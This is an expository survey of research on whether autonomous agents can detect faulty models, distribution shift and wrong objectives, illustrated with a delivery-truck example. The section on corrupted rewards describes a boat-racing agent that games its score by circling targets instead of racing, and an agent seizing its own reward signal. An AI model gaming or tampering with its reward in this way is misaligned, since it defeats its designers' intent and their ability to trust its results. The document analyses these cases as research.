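The surprise index of a result is the total probability, under the agent's model, of all less probable results. Values near 0 indicate a surprising result and values near 1 an unsurprising one. If an agent expects a heads probability of 0.6 and gets 50 heads in 100 tosses, the less probable results are fewer than 50 heads or more than 69, so the surprise index is about 0.04.

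The index depends on how one describes the outcome, so someone has to choose what to measure, as with other tests of fit. If the agent instead expects a fair coin and looks at the exact sequence of heads and tails, no sequence is less probable than any other, so the index is 0 for every sequence, however ordinary.

In *Using Surprise Index for Competency Assessment in Autonomous Decision-Making*, Ratheesh, Dagan and colleagues (2023) propose the index as a measure of model validity, one of the indicators for which Israelsen and colleagues had no formula. Computing the index directly is hard because the number of possible outcomes grows exponentially with the number of observations. Ratheesh and colleagues derive an exact formula for observations with a joint Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. It requires only a standard chi-square table and the squared distance of the observations from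 their predicted values, adjusted for their expected spread and correlations. If the truck expects to reach a checkpoint after 20 minutes, with a standard deviation of 2, and arrives after 24, the index is about 0.05. They checked the formula against a brute-force calculation in a simple positioning problem. They then applied it to simulated spacecraft steered by a learned policy, and report that the index could indicate how well the craft followed the required orbit.

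An index that stays close to 1 can also be a sign that the model is wrong. If the model is right, the index of a continuous measurement is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Readings that are always unsurprising therefore suggest that the model overstates its uncertainty.

### Reassessing after a surprise

A forecast made before departure can go out of date, but repeating all the simulations at every step would waste the truck's computing time. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) uses the surprise index to decide when a new forecast is worthwhile. Before the task starts, the agent simulates it and stores the predicted range of certain quantities for each time step. During the task, it compares these predictions with what it observes. If the index for any quantity falls below a threshold, such as 0.05, the agent simulates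 the rest of the task from its current position and reports a new level of confidence.

They tested this with a simulated agent that had to deliver cargo to one of three destinations on a grid. Hitting too many craters would break the agent, and dust zones made it harder to control. One version chose its destination at random. Another assessed each destination at the start and chose the one it was most confident of reaching. The third did the same but reassessed after surprises and could change its destination. Each version attempted 100 deliveries with fixed obstacles and 100 with obstacles that moved after ten steps without the agent's knowledge.

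When the obstacles stayed put, both versions that assessed themselves made significantly more deliveries than the random one, and reassessment didn't help further. When the obstacles moved, the version that reassessed did significantly better than both of the others. The test suited the method well because the agent monitored the number of craters and dust zones it could see, and the experimenters changed exactly these.

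In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (2024), Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir moved on to a wheeled robot that had to drive along a planned path. It monitored its position in three dimensions, and its model score at each moment was the lowest of the three surprise indices. They made 20 runs in each condition, both in simulation and with a real robot, and averaged the score over each run.

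| Condition | Mean score, simulated robot | Mean score, real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rough ground that the model includes | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Rough ground that the model leaves out | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Obstacle that the model leaves out | 0.08 | 0.26 |

The score clearly fell when the model was wrong. But the scores for the accurate model look too high, since the average could not exceed 0.5 if the predicted ranges were correct. The model probably overstated its uncertainty. In some simulations, Conlon and colleagues had set a minimum spread for its predictions to prevent overconfidence. This reduces false alarms, but the robot will also miss small errors.

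In simulation, a surprise check took about 0.003 seconds and a new forecast about 46 seconds. With a higher threshold, the robot updated its forecast more often, which used more computing time but brought the forecasts closer to those it would have made by reassessing at every step. Conlon and colleagues treated these step-by-step forecasts as the correct answers, although the same model produced them. The experiment therefore measures how up to date the robot's forecasts were, but provides little evidence of whether they were true.

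An agent also can't tell from a surprise alone what caused it. In ten demonstrations, someone put a cardboard box in the robot's path. The robot's camera recognised the box from its markers and added it to the model, so the new simulations predicted failure. The robot reported very bad confidence, and an experimenter took over and steered it around the box. If something the camera could not recognise had slowed the robot instead, the robot would have noticed it was behind schedule. But its new simulations would have used the same faulty model, so it might have gone on expecting normal speed for the rest of the trip.

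### Evidence the agent never collects

Every test so far needs an observation that conflicts with the model, and an agent's own choices partly determine what it observes. A simple example is a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers. Suppose an agent knows that lever A pays 1 half the time. Lever B pays 1 with a probability of either 0.8 or 0.2, and the agent thinks there is a 40% chance that the probability is 0.8. On average it expects 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44 from B and 0.5 from A, so if it considers only the next pull, it chooses A. Pulling A teaches it nothing about B, so it keeps choosing A even if B's probability is really 0.8.

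An agent that looks further ahead can avoid this. One win on B would raise its estimate for B to about 0.64, and it could then keep pulling B. With two pulls left, trying B first has the same expected total as pulling A twice, and with three or more, trying B first is better. But if the agent's rule is to give up on B after two losses in a row at the start, it has a 4% chance of abandoning a lever that wins 80% of the time, and it will then never discover the mistake.

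Goodness-of-fit tests don't help here because all the agent's later data come from lever A, where its predictions are accurate. Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium, in which the agent's beliefs match the results of its actions, and those actions are best given its beliefs. Its beliefs about other actions can be wrong indefinitely. If a truck's model wrongly rates the harbour road as dangerous, the truck will avoid that road, and its delivery records will contain nothing to contradict the model's rating.

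### Dogmatic priors

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that the problem can persist even in an agent that considers every computable environment. The agent is AIXI, which Hutter proposed as a theoretical ideal of general intelligence. AIXI gives some probability to each of these environments, updates by Bayes' rule and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. It has no computing limits, so bounded rationality isn't the cause of the problem.

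Leike and Hutter take any computable policy, however bad, and construct an environment that behaves just as AIXI would otherwise expect while the agent follows that policy. If the agent ever departs from the policy, its rewards drop to zero forever. Their "dogmatic prior" is a set of starting probabilities that gives this environment a very high weight.

While the agent obeys, the punishing environment and the ordinary mixture of environments assign the same probability to everything it sees, so no observation can shift the odds between them. If the punishing environment starts with a weight of 1/(1 + ε), where ε is a small positive number, it keeps that weight. With rewards between 0 and 1, the agent expects at most ε/(1 + ε) from disobeying, which is less than ε. It therefore keeps obeying as long as it expects more than ε from obeying. If ε is 0.05, the agent is about 95% sure that disobedience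 would bring punishment, and it will keep obeying for an average reward of 0.06 even in a world where it could safely earn 1 by disobeying.

The proof shows that such priors exist, but not that a reasonable designer would choose one. Still, the designer can't count on experience to correct the choice, because AIXI learns to predict the results of its own policy but generally not those of actions it never takes. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof to other classes of environments.

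The usual remedy is to make the agent explore more than it thinks worthwhile. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. In the example above, the agent would pick something other than the punishing environment about once in 21 draws. If it then disobeyed and received any reward, it would know that the threat was false. But if the threat were real, it would lose all future reward by disobeying. The agent can't tell which case it is in without trying, and a truck's designers may have good reasons for a rule such as never driving onto a frozen lake.

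### Agents that doubt their own models

A more cautious agent might keep a rival model in reserve. In *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021), an agent uses one model to make decisions and switches to another if the second fits the data better by a large enough margin. The agent compares them by dividing the probability of the observations under the rival model by their probability under the current one. For example, suppose the agent's current model says a coin lands heads with probability 0.6, and its rival model has the correct value of 0.5. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, the ratio is only about 7.7. If the agent requires a ratio of 20 before it switches, it will need about 150 tosses.

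The coin produces the same data whatever the agent believes. When the data instead depend on the agent's actions, Ba proves that a false model can survive against any rival, including the true one, if it has a self-confirming equilibrium that the agent has some chance of reaching and never leaving. No rival can do better there, because the false model already fits everything the agent sees. The agent must also start with firmly entrenched beliefs. If it starts out more open-minded, some rival will always make it give up its model. Considering too many rivals is also risky, because one of them may fit the data better by chance and displace even a true model.

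Ba's examples suggest that some errors are more persistent than others. Extremely pessimistic investors stay out of the stock market, so they never see that they are wrong, while extremely optimistic ones trade and gradually learn the truth. In another example, a person who misjudges their own ability blames any unexpected result on something else, such as a teammate. Ba finds that overconfidence is more likely to persist than underconfidence because of how the person's beliefs about the teammate feed back into their own effort. The result therefore applies even to someone who gets no pleasure from a flattering self-image.

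An agent can also doubt its model without a rival model. In *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025), an agent worries that the true model is missing from its list and hedges against that possibility. Its worry fades when one of its models explains past observations well. Lanzani shows this can lead to cycles. A truck that distrusts its model might take a safe detour where the model happens to work well, regain its trust, return to the direct route where the model works badly, and lose trust again. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (Jin, 2026) reports that Fudenberg and Mudekereza (2026) found that a penalty on complex models can stop these cycles.

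Agents without such fears can also cycle between actions. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) studies agents that use Thompson sampling when all their hypotheses are false, and finds that their behaviour may keep changing however much data they collect. Suppose a firm considers two hypotheses about its customers. Under the first, 80% will buy at a price of 1 and 50% at a price of 2, so the higher price earns more. Under the second, 60% will buy at 1 and 20% at 2, so the lower price earns more. In fact, 75% buy at 1 and 30% at 2. When the firm charges 2, its sales fit the second hypothesis better, so it switches to 1. Its sales then fit the first hypothesis better, so it switches back to 2. The lower price earns more, 0.75 per customer against 0.60, but the firm keeps abandoning it. Thompson sampling, which would free an agent from a dogmatic prior, doesn't help this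 firm because neither of its hypotheses is right about both prices.

Jin shows that a learner can reach a false conclusion even when the truth is among its hypotheses. In her example, a worker wants to know why her career has been unsuccessful. She may have no ability, in which case her circumstances make no difference, or she may have some ability that bad circumstances exactly cancel out. Both explanations predict the same results, yet Bayesian updating leads her to conclude that she has no ability.

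This is because the first explanation requires only that her ability be close to zero, which would make her record about what one would expect under almost any circumstances. The second explanation requires both her ability and her circumstances to be close to particular values. As her record gets longer, the range of values that count as close narrows, by a factor of about √n after n observations. This narrowing applies to one quantity under the first explanation and two under the second, so the odds in favour of the first grow in proportion to √n, even if the second is true. A move to another team could settle the question, but a worker who is convinced that she has no ability may see no reason to ask for one.

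## Can an agent tell that its data do not represent the task?

An agent's model may fit all its data and still mislead the agent because the data came from different tasks. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations the data came from and those the agent now faces.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose the truck has made 300 deliveries without a failure. The usual formula for a confidence interval doesn't work here because it gives an interval of zero width when there are no failures. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, give the common substitute, the rule of three. If an event has not occurred in n independent trials, 3/n approximates the upper 95% bound on its probability well. For the truck, this is 1%. A truck with a failure rate of 1% would complete 300 deliveries without a failure with probability 0.99<sup>300</sup>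 ≈ 0.049, and a higher rate would make that less likely. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the rule to surgeons, who might otherwise assume that a technique is safe because nothing has gone wrong yet.

The bound holds only for deliveries from the same source as the 300. Suppose 5% of the new deliveries are night runs, which the truck has never made. In the worst case they all fail, so the bound on the overall failure rate rises to

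0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 0.06.

More daytime experience hardly helps. After 3,000 clean daytime runs the bound would still be about 5.1%.

The truck can't get the 5% figure from its record either. If night runs had made up 5% of its earlier work, the chance of meeting none in 300 deliveries would have been about one in five million. The night runs must therefore come from a change in the truck's work, which the old record doesn't contain. Unless the dispatcher reports the change, the truck has to notice it from the new deliveries.

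### Why the inputs are not enough

Before a delivery, the truck has inputs, such as the address and the sensor readings, but not the outcome. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes several kinds of shift by what changes. In covariate shift, the inputs change, but the right answer for each input stays the same. In label shift, some answers become more common, but each answer still goes with the same kinds of inputs. In concept shift, the relationship between inputs and answers changes.

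Concept shift may not change the inputs. If the gang buys faster motorcycles, the sensors may report the same positions as before, although positions that used to lead to a safe delivery now lead to a capture. Inputs can also change without concept shift. When the town puts up Christmas lights, every camera image looks different, but the gang behaves as before. An alarm that compares new inputs with old ones would go off for the lights but not for the motorcycles.

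### Learning in one place and predicting in another

Can a cleverer use of the inputs get round this? Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied a learner that has examples with answers from its old task and examples without answers from its new one. An earlier result by Ben-David and others limits how badly any of the learner's rules can do on the new task:

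new error ≤ old error + d + λ.

Here d measures how different the two sets of inputs are. Any two of the learner's candidate rules may disagree on some region of inputs, and the share of old inputs in that region may differ from the share of new ones. The largest such difference over all pairs of rules, doubled, is d. The other term, λ, is the lowest total error that any single candidate rule makes on the two tasks. If the old error is 2%, d is 0.04 and λ is 0.03, the new error is at most 9%. The learner can estimate d from inputs alone, but it would need answers from the new task to find λ.

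Ben-David and colleagues show that both terms have to be small even under covariate shift, which much of the research on the subject assumes.

House numbers can illustrate their argument. Suppose the truck has delivered safely to every odd-numbered house on a street numbered 1 to 200, and its new deliveries are all to even-numbered houses. Its candidate rules have the form "houses up to number t are safe and the rest are dangerous", so two rules can disagree only about a stretch of consecutive houses. Any such stretch contains almost the same share of the odd houses as of the even ones, so d is at most 0.02. The covariate shift assumption also holds, because no house appears in both sets and therefore none can be safe in one and dangerous in the other.

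Suppose that in one possible world all the even houses are safe, and in another they are all dangerous because the gang watches that side of the street. The truck has the same records and the same list of new addresses in both worlds. A rule that misjudges 30% of the even houses in one world misjudges 70% of them in the other, so any rule the truck chooses will misjudge at least half of them in one of the two. The general theorem is that for every learner and any amount of data, there is a world in which the learner's error is at least 1/2 with a probability of at least 1/2. λ is 0 if the even houses are safe and 0.99 if they are dangerous, so assuming that λ is small rules out the world where they are dangerous.

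The theorem applies whenever the learner's candidate rules have a VC dimension much smaller than the number of possible inputs. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs to which the rules can give every possible combination of answers. The truck's rules have a VC dimension of 1.

A popular way to adapt is to give more weight to the old examples that look most like the new inputs. Ben-David and colleagues show that this can work very well or fail completely, and that the learner can't tell which to expect. Suppose the truck's past deliveries were spread evenly along a 100-kilometre road and were safe except between kilometres 70 and 90. Among rules of the form "safe up to kilometre t", the best is t = 70, which is wrong only about the last ten kilometres. The new deliveries are all in those last ten kilometres. With re-weighting, the truck considers only its past deliveries there,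 all of which were safe, and concludes that the new ones will be safe too.

The new addresses are the same whether nothing has changed or the gang has moved to the end of the road. If nothing has changed, the re-weighted rule is always right about the new deliveries and the original rule is always wrong. If the gang has moved, the reverse is true.

These results don't apply to a learner that has some answers from the new task. One delivery to an even-numbered house would show which of the two worlds the truck was in, although a real agent has to consider many more than two. Without such answers, even strong assumptions may not be enough in practice. Ben-David and Urner find in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that the amount of data needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. But in some settings most of that data can be inputs without answers, which are often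 easy to collect.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

An agent could more modestly try only to recognise unfamiliar kinds of input, so that it can decline to act on them. This is called out-of-distribution detection. The agent learns from familiar inputs alone, then must sort a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar ones. Fang, Li and colleagues studied when this is possible in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) and extended their answer in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). They call detection learnable if a single algorithm, given enough data, can get arbitrarily close to the performance of the best of its candidate rules in every situation under consideration.

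If those situations include every possible pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions, detection is not learnable for any set of rules that leaves the agent a real choice, because some inputs could belong to either group. Suppose fog blurs 20% of familiar sensor readings and 50% of unfamiliar ones. If 10% of readings are unfamiliar, flagging all the foggy ones causes false alarms on 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of readings, while letting them through misses 0.1 × 0.5 = 5%. If half the readings are unfamiliar, flagging causes false alarms on 10% and letting them through misses 25%. The best rule therefore depends on how common unfamiliar readings are, which the agent can't learn from training data that contain none of them.

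Fang and colleagues prove that even without overlap, no single algorithm can learn detection for every pair if three conditions hold: the rules have a finite VC dimension, there is no limit to how many inputs a rule can accept as familiar, and for every input, at least one rule would flag it. Rules based on standard neural networks generally meet these conditions when the number of possible inputs is infinite. For fully connected networks, an algorithm can learn detection for all non-overlapping pairs only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

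An agent has a better chance of learning to detect unfamiliar inputs if it faces a narrower range of situations. If inputs are bounded and the familiar ones can come from only finitely many distributions, detection is learnable exactly when, for each of those distributions, a single rule is close to the best possible both on the familiar inputs and on every kind of unfamiliar input that might accompany them. Fang and colleagues say this theory supports detection for images that clearly differ from the familiar ones in subject and style, but they conclude that "we should not expect a universally working OOD detection algorithm".

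Detectors nonetheless do reasonably well on standard benchmarks. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, offer a possible explanation. They, too, find that a lack of overlap is not enough, even with no restriction on the rules and no advance limit on how many examples the learner may use. But they prove that detection becomes learnable if there is a known minimum gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The learner can then accept any input within that distance of a training example and flag everything else. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as its examples fill in the familiar region. A modified form of this method works without a gap if either distribution is sufficiently smooth.

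Popular benchmarks tend to have such gaps, which may be why detectors succeed on them. An agent in a new town has no guarantee of such a gap, and it can't tell from its training examples how far away the nearest unfamiliar input is. It can also have too few examples to cover the possible inputs. If each measurement is divided into ten intervals, two measurements give 100 cells, but twenty give 10<sup>20</sup>. Even a perfect detector would show only that an input was unfamiliar, and the agent's answer may still be right, as with the Christmas lights.

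### Certify or reject

Other researchers aim for less than full detection and get stronger guarantees. Many learning algorithms are fast only if their inputs follow a particular distribution, such as the Gaussian. Testing this directly is generally infeasible. No finite sample can establish that a distribution is close to Gaussian in the strict sense of total variation distance. For inputs of n zeros and ones, testing whether all combinations are equally likely takes on the order of 2<sup>n/2</sup>/ε² examples, where ε is the smallest difference the test must detect.

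Rubinfeld and Vasilyan (2022), in *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms*, noticed that a learner doesn't need to know so much. They pair the learner with a tester that has to meet two conditions:

- It is unlikely that the tester accepts the data and the learner then fails to get within ε of the best rule in its class.
- If the inputs do follow the assumed distribution, the tester will probably accept.

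An unusual distribution may pass the test if the learner still works on it. The main example is the halfspace, a rule that multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. The tester compares the data's low-degree moments, which are averages of measurements and of their products, with those of a Gaussian. If they match closely enough, a polynomial can approximate any halfspace well on these data, and the learner fits such a polynomial. The tester and learner together run in time n<sup>Õ(1/ε⁴)</sup> for n measurements, where Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors. Later work reduced the exponent to Õ(1/ε²). *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) credits much of the field's success to estimating moments and fitting polynomials in this way.

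A learner can check its rule by trying it on fresh examples if some rule in the class is perfect, but not if some of the answers in the data are corrupted. Then a learner that measures an error of 12% can't tell whether the best available rule would have had an error of 11% or of 2%.

Rubinfeld and Vasilyan assume that the learner will use its rule on the same distribution it was trained on. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, drop this assumption. Their learner gets old examples with answers and new inputs without them, and must either reject or output a rule. They make no assumptions about the new inputs. In the simplest case, where some rule in the class is right about both tasks, the guarantee is:

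- Soundness: with probability at least 1 − δ, if the learner accepts, its rule has an error of at most ε on the new task.
- Completeness: if the new inputs have the same distribution as the old ones, the learner accepts with probability at least 1 − δ.

The 100-kilometre road illustrates one of their methods. Suppose past deliveries were safe at every address up to kilometre 68 and failed at every address from kilometre 72 onwards, with none in between. If some rule of the form "safe up to kilometre t" is right about both old and new deliveries, t must lie in the doubtful stretch between 68 and 72. The truck picks 70 and looks at 250 new addresses. If only five are in the doubtful stretch, its rule is wrong about at most 2% of the 250, even if the other 245 are bunched together in a way the truck has never seen. If 200 are in the doubtful stretch, it should reject.

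This method can require exponentially many examples when a halfspace gives the same answer to nearly every old input, because such examples hardly constrain the weights. Klivans and colleagues handle these cases by matching moments. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so if the moments of the old and new inputs agree, polynomials that are close on the old inputs are also close on the new ones. This approach covers several other kinds of rule, but the number of moments grows quickly. With 100 measurements, there are about 4.6 million moments up to the fourth degree.

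The running times below are for d measurements. As before, O hides constants.

| Kind of rule | Distribution of old inputs | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Halfspace with a threshold of zero | Gaussian and similar single-peaked distributions | polynomial in d and 1/ε |
| Any halfspace, if one is right about both tasks | Gaussian | d<sup>O(log 1/ε)</sup> |
| Any halfspace | Gaussian, or uniform on ±1 | d<sup>Õ(1/ε²)</sup> |
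| Intersection of ℓ halfspaces | Gaussian, or uniform on ±1 | d<sup>Õ(ℓ⁶/ε²)</sup> |
| Decision tree of size s | uniform on ±1 | d<sup>O(log(s/ε))</sup> |

With 100 measurements and ε = 0.1, the second row comes to about 40,000 steps and the third to 10<sup>200</sup>, ignoring constants. Even in the polynomial case, the test uses many new inputs. Their number is proportional to d⁴/(ε²δ), which is 20 million for ten measurements, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, before multiplying by a constant. The proof requires this many, but fewer may be enough in practice.

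For some kinds of rule, checking the data is much harder than learning the rule. One example is monotone functions, where changing an input from −1 to +1 never changes the answer from "yes" to "no". Without distribution shift, known algorithms learn them in roughly 2<sup>√d</sup> time, but Klivans and colleagues prove that any learner with their guarantee needs time exponential in d. The same gap exists for convex sets. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan found similar gaps in their own setting, so there is no general method for adding a fast test to an existing learning algorithm.

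### What the certificate leaves open

If no rule is right about both tasks, the guarantee weakens to an error of at most a constant times λ, plus ε. Klivans and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this dependence on λ. On the street with the dangerous even-numbered houses, λ is 0.99, so the truck could accept, be wrong about every new delivery and still satisfy the guarantee. The theorem is therefore consistent with the impossibility results. The agent still has to assume, without being able to check, that some rule in its class works in both places. Faster motorcycles, for example, could make this assumption false without changing any of the inputs.

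Completeness is also a weak guarantee because it only requires the learner to accept when the two input distributions are identical. A learner that rejected after even a trivial change would still satisfy it. Some of the algorithms accept in more cases than this. For example, the one for halfspaces with a threshold of zero can accept any new inputs from the same broad family of distributions.

Rejecting the whole batch is wasteful if only a few inputs are doubtful. In PQ learning, which Goldwasser and colleagues introduced in 2020, the agent instead declines to answer on individual inputs. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) summarises the guarantee of their algorithm, Rejectron. Under several assumptions, and for a suitable value ε*, Rejectron has an error below 2ε* on the new inputs and declines less than a fraction ε* of the old ones. The guarantee does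 not similarly limit how many new inputs it declines, so a truck in a very different town might decline nearly all of them.

*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) connects the two approaches. One of its algorithms extracts, from a learner that rejects a batch, a test that tells individual old and new inputs apart slightly better than chance. The advantage is on the order of 1/m, where m is the number of new inputs the learner uses.

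### How far the guarantees reach

Halfspaces and decision trees are very different from the networks used in current AI systems. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) came closer to those systems by giving the first provably efficient algorithms of this kind for neural networks. The learner predicts a number instead of "yes" or "no". If it accepts, its error on the new task is at most the best achievable error on the old task, plus λ, plus ε, with errors measured as root-mean-square.

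For networks with one hidden layer and a standard sigmoid (S-shaped) response, the algorithm runs in polynomial time if the old inputs are bounded and their averages don't depend too much on rare extremes. For a broader class of networks with k neurons in the first hidden layer and depth t, the running time contains a factor of 2<sup>Õ(k√k·2<sup>t−1</sup>/ε)</sup>. With ten neurons, one hidden layer (t = 2) and ε = 0.1, this is about 2<sup>632</sup>, ignoring the factors hidden by Õ, and each further layer doubles the exponent. These are upper limits, so better algorithms may exist, but the present guarantees are practical only for small, shallow networks.

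The agent also needs some assurance that the answers in the new task are not too extreme. Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that a condition of this sort is necessary, and the agent can't confirm it from inputs alone. The certificate also covers only the function that their algorithm fits by a form of polynomial regression, so an agent that already runs on a large trained network can't use the method to certify that network.

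*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) proposes another standard for judging the learner's error. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) is more practical and addresses how to detect harmful shift in tabular foundation models, which are large pretrained networks that make predictions from tables of data.

For many agents, a few outcomes from the new task may be more informative than any amount of analysis of its inputs. If thirty supervised trial deliveries in the new town all succeeded, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 10%. This bound assumes only that the trial deliveries are a random sample of future deliveries, so it requires no assumption about λ or the distribution of inputs.

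## Can an agent tell that its objective is wrong?

A truck can learn from trial deliveries how often it fails only if it can recognise a failure. Suppose the truck judges its results by its stated objective, the reward function its designers gave it, and this function ignores crushed doughnuts. If the truck crushes the doughnuts on all thirty trial deliveries, it will still count every delivery as a success.

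More experience won't correct a wrong objective the way it can correct a wrong model. A transition model predicts what will happen next, so observations can contradict it. A reward function ranks outcomes without predicting anything, and an agent that ranks policies by reward will always prefer the one that earns the most. To tell that its objective is wrong, the agent needs evidence about what its designers or users wanted. This is also why Israelsen and colleagues have no formula for correctness, the counterpart of coverage in their alignment indicator.

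### When the reward signal is wrong

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. In 2016, Amodei and Clark trained such an agent on a boat-racing game. It found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly, earning a high score while losing every race. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) treats this as one case of a general problem. Other cases include a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward, and an agent that takes control of its own reward signal.

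They extend the MDP by giving each state s a true reward, between 0 and 1, and a corruption function C<sub>s</sub> that turns it into the reward the agent observes:

observed reward(s) = C<sub>s</sub>(true reward(s)).

Regret measures an agent's performance by the true reward it loses compared with an agent that knows exactly which world it is in. If any true rewards and any corruption are possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

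Suppose the truck can spend each day at depot A, where it observes a reward of 0.9, or at depot B, where it observes 0.2. In one world these readings are right. In another, the sensor reports 1 minus the true reward, so A is worth 0.1 and B 0.8. The truck observes the same rewards in both worlds. If it always goes to A, it loses nothing in the first world and 0.7 a day in the second. If it always goes to B, the reverse is true. If it splits its time equally, it loses an average of 0.35 a day in either world, half of 0.7, and this is the smallest loss it can guarantee. The general proof pairs every world with one whose true rewards are flipped in this way.

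Everitt and colleagues don't find this surprising, since unrestricted corruption leaves no connection between observed and true rewards. They therefore make the problem much easier by assuming that at most a few states are corrupt, that the agent can never get trapped and can stay wherever it likes, and that at least half of the states outside a known safe set have a true reward of 1/2 or more. Even then, an agent that uses Bayesian updating to pursue the true reward can do almost as badly as possible. With 100 states that might be corrupt, two of which are, its long-run regret can be 0.99 per step. The agent settles in a state whose observed reward it considers the best sign of a high true reward, and that state may be corrupt.

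An agent has difficulty telling that a reward is wrong when it learns about each state's reward only while it is in that state. If a faulty sensor reports a completed delivery whenever the truck enters a certain car park, nothing the truck observes there will contradict the sensor. But the truck could learn about the car park from the bakery's records when it is back at the depot. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn all the true rewards in a finite expected time if it can get reports about every state either from a state it knows to be reliable or from more than 2q states, where q is the largest number of states that can give false reports. If q is three, seven reports are enough, because at least four of them must be right.

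Ordinary reinforcement learning meets this condition only if there is no corruption. An agent that watches a person act does somewhat better, but it mainly learns about states it can easily reach from its current one. Everitt and colleagues think that stories about human life, or careful evaluations by a supervisor in the laboratory, could realistically meet the condition.

Their proof assumes that errors depend on where the agent receives a report, not on what the report is about. This is plausible for faulty sensors but less so for mistaken people. If the bakery owner wrongly believes that parking there counts as a delivery, all seven reports may contain his mistake. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that handling such systematic errors requires different assumptions.

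Without better data, an agent can still limit the damage by quantilising, which means picking at random among states whose observed reward is above a threshold rather than always seeking the highest observed reward. Suppose one state in 1,000 is corrupt and good states are plentiful. The agent never finds out which state is corrupt, but with a threshold of about 0.97 it chooses among at least 32 states, so it has at most about a 3% chance of picking the corrupt one, and its regret is at most about 0.06 per step.

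### Reading the objective from behaviour

If nobody can write down the right rewards, the agent could try to infer them by watching someone who knows what they want, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. Ng and Russell recognised in 2000 that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good.

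*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes how Amin and Singh divided this ambiguity into two kinds. The first is harmless, such as not knowing whether to double every reward. The second arises because the observer has seen too few situations. For example, a dispatcher who always sends the truck by the hill road may care about speed or about avoiding the gang. Her choice in a town where the quickest road is also the most dangerous would show which. In principle, an observer can resolve this second kind by watching optimal behaviour in enough different environments.

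Armstrong and Mindermann add another ambiguity, which arises because people make mistakes and may remain however much the observer sees. Suppose the dispatcher sends the truck past the clubhouse and the gang catches it. She may have misjudged the danger, or she may not care about the doughnuts. To tell which, the observer has to infer both her reward function, R, and her planner, p, the process, with all its biases, that turns her rewards into behaviour. A pair fits if p(R) equals her policy.

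Any reward function can be made to fit the observed behaviour by pairing it with a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the rewards are. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the person's policy perfectly, so further observation could not teach it anything, yet it still can't rule out any reward function. By the result on corrupted rewards, whatever the observer then does on the person's behalf may have at least half the worst possible regret.

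Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to generate the policy, and three absurd pairs need hardly any more than that:

- The person wants nothing and just happens to follow this policy.
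- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever they do and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person gets a reward of −1 for doing whatever they do and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

An observer can't even tell a sensible explanation from its opposite by choosing the simpler one. If the dispatcher wants deliveries to succeed and plans fairly well, the observer can also explain her behaviour by supposing she wants them to fail and plans very badly. The two explanations are about equally simple, because a program can turn one into the other by reversing two signs.

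These results depend on the programming language, because in a contrived one the sensible pair could have the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann prove them for languages that can express a few basic operations briefly. They also conjecture that the sensible pair is much more complex than the absurd ones, because a realistic account of human bias would need a lot of detail. For instance, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

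People nevertheless infer each other's preferences every day and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others tend to want and which mistakes they tend to make. A machine would need such "normative assumptions" too, and it couldn't get them from observation alone. A common one is that people are noisily rational, meaning that they make random errors but make worse errors less often. If the dispatcher makes the same mistake repeatedly, an agent with this assumption will conclude that she wants the result. The assumption makes inference possible, but the agent has to accept it without proof, as it does its other design assumptions.

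### Treating the stated reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that an agent should treat the reward function a designer writes as an observation about the intended one, and interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind. The paper assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that lead to good behaviour in those situations. The written reward is therefore good evidence about what the designer wants in those situations but very weak evidence about what they want in others.

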